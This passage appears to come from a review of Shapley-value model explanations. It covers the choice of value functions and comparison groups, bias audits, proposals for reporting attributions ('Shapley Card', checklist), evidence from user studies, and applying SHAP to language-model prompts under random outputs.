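*Shapley Explanations* recommends the marginal value function for questions about the model. For questions about the world, it recommends the conditional one if the reader wants to know what tends to go together, and the causal one if they want to know the effect of a change. A question about what would have happened to one particular person also requires equations for how each feature depends on its causes.

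The review presents this as a way to resolve the dispute over features the model doesn't use, but it works only for readers who know which question they are asking.

The last choice is the allocation rule. Weighting all feature orders equally is a reasonable default when nothing distinguishes them. Someone who wants to credit causes before their effects, or to know only what happens when one feature is removed, has a reason to use another rule.

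### Choices for common questions

| Question | Output | Comparison group | Absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the model get this case wrong? | The class it gets wrong | Similar cases it gets right | Marginal |
| Does the model use sex directly? | The decision | The whole population | Marginal |
| Does sex predict the model's decisions, directly or through proxies? | The decision | The whole population | Conditional |
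| Why did the bank refuse this applicant? | The score or the decision | Approved applicants | Marginal |
| What would happen if the applicant earned more? | The score or the decision | Approved applicants | Causal |
| Which measurements carry information about the outcome? | The model's loss | The whole population | Conditional |

For debugging, attributions are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. Pliatsika simulated auditions for a survival show. Contestants with muscle mass between 50 and 100 get "maybe" if they are men, or if they are women taller than 50. Contestants with more muscle get "yes", and those with less get "no". A neural network trained on these data gave some contestants "no" instead of the correct "maybe". Their attributions differed mainly in the attribution to height from those of similar contestants correctly classified as "maybe". Changing only the height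 then showed that the network's cutoff was about 50.3 instead of 50.

The bias audit has two rows because people still disagree about what it should detect. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In their data, all good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, the marginal attributions are 0.10 for sex and 0 for lifting, while the conditional ones are 0.05 each. They object that the conditional attributions hide the model's complete reliance on sex. But the marginal attribution for sex would miss a model's use of a proxy for sex, so an auditor who cares about both direct and proxy bias needs both attributions.

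For applicants, Pliatsika suggests a comparison group of similar people, whose features are more attainable, while Merrick and Taly use everyone the bank accepted. A group of similar people who were successful would satisfy both concerns. Another contestant in the simulated auditions, a woman with muscle mass 91 and height 47, got "no". SHAP's default explanation ranked her muscle mass first. Pliatsika instead explained the outcome "maybe" and compared her with contestants who got it. Muscle mass received no credit and gender received the most, which fits the rule, because a man with her measurements would have got "maybe". Pliatsika changed the output and the comparison group together, so the example doesn't show how much each change contributed.

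A remaining objection to using conditional attributions to study data is that a better model might make them unnecessary, as with the Elastic Net in the cancer example.

### Reporting the choices

Pliatsika combines most of these choices in one definition:

v(S) = E[ g(f(X)) ], where X follows p_S

Here g turns the model's output into the quantity to explain, such as a probability, membership of one class or a position in a ranking. The distribution p_S supplies the missing values when only the features in S are known, and it depends on the background data D. The players form a set Z, which may group some of the model's inputs or leave some out. The attributions are the Shapley values of this game.

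Pliatsika proposes publishing these choices with every attribution, on a "Shapley Card" with eight entries. For the credit example, it might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended context | Explain a refusal to the applicant |
| Case explained | Applicant with an income of 50 |
| Model (f) | Linear credit score |
| Target (g) | The score itself |
| Reference (D) | Approved applicants, with a mean income of 60 |
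| Attributes (Z) | Each input separately |
| Assumptions (p_S) | Marginal distribution |
| Other | Exact calculation |

A reader who also had the card for the +0.1 attribution could see from the reference entry why the sign differs.

The checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026 has ten items. Five overlap with the card: the model and its output, the features, the reference data, the value function and the method of sampling coalitions. The others are the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, a check that the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. Unlike the card, the checklist calls for evidence about the attributions, but it has no item for the purpose of the explanation.

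A report can easily omit something, as Sarpong and Commey's own credit example does. They use 1,000 background rows to represent the training data. The tree algorithm is exact only for those rows, but they cite its exactness as the reason for reporting no sampling error. The checklist also requires measures of both faithfulness and stability, and they report only faithfulness.

When two methods disagree, the analyst can check that both explain the same output for the same features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

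Pliatsika argues that a single standard method fixes a standard question, which may not be the reader's, even if it is easier for readers and makes models easier to compare. Pliatsika also argues that full knowledge of the causes in the data would not leave only one correct attribution, because someone would still have to choose the output and the comparison group. The credit example supports this, since its two attributions differ without any disagreement about causes.

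### Does disclosure help readers?

None of these proposals comes with a test on users. Il Idrissi and colleagues support their recipe with worked formulas, Pliatsika gives case studies, and Sarpong and Commey offer their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

The closest evidence comes from studies of other additions to SHAP. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated SHAP plots as easier to understand when generated text put them in context, while doctors reported little difference between generic and contextual text. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the text was not a list of technical choices. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts skipped the detailed attributions and went straight to the recommendation. The researchers had included raw SHAP values for transparency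 but removed them because they didn't help people unfamiliar with the method.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law. Some participants called SHAP plots uninformative or potentially misleading, though they also thought a plot could show customers where to inquire further.

A full card or checklist is therefore more likely to help an auditor or another researcher than an applicant. In the credit example, one sentence can tell the applicant the two choices that matter most: "Compared with approved applicants, your income lowered your score by 0.1."

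### Prompts and random text

With a language model, the players can be words, sentences or facts in a prompt, and removing one means deleting it. The output is harder to handle because it is text, and the same prompt can produce different text each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) runs the model on a prompt that contains only the parts in S, then defines v(S) as the similarity between this answer and the answer to the full prompt, calculated from numerical representations of the two texts. A high attribution means that a part of the prompt helps reproduce the original answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The empty coalition, a prompt with none of the parts, also has a value because a language model responds even to an empty prompt.

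Randomness in the model's answers breaks the efficiency axiom. Suppose a prompt lists two symptoms, fever and rash. The value v({fever}) has weight +½ in fever's attribution and −½ in rash's, so it should cancel when the two are added. If the model is run separately for each attribution and the values come out as 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is off by 0.1. Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and the null player axiom as satisfied, but only in the sense that equal observed values lead to equal scores. A word with no influence on the answers would still usually get a nonzero score, because two random answers rarely match exactly.

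Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it restores all three axioms and reduces the number of model runs. However, the attributions then describe one random set of answers and can make the model look more predictable than it is. Storing the average of several answers for each coalition would reduce this problem and keep the axioms, but would require more runs.

Besides leave-one-out, they consider another fast method, which computes Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring parts. This method violates efficiency and symmetry. In a small experiment, they gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked it for a diagnosis. Of the three alternatives, the stored-answer method agreed most consistently with Shapley values computed from fresh answers. However, those reference values were random, and the experiment didn't test whether the attributions helped anyone judge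 a diagnosis.
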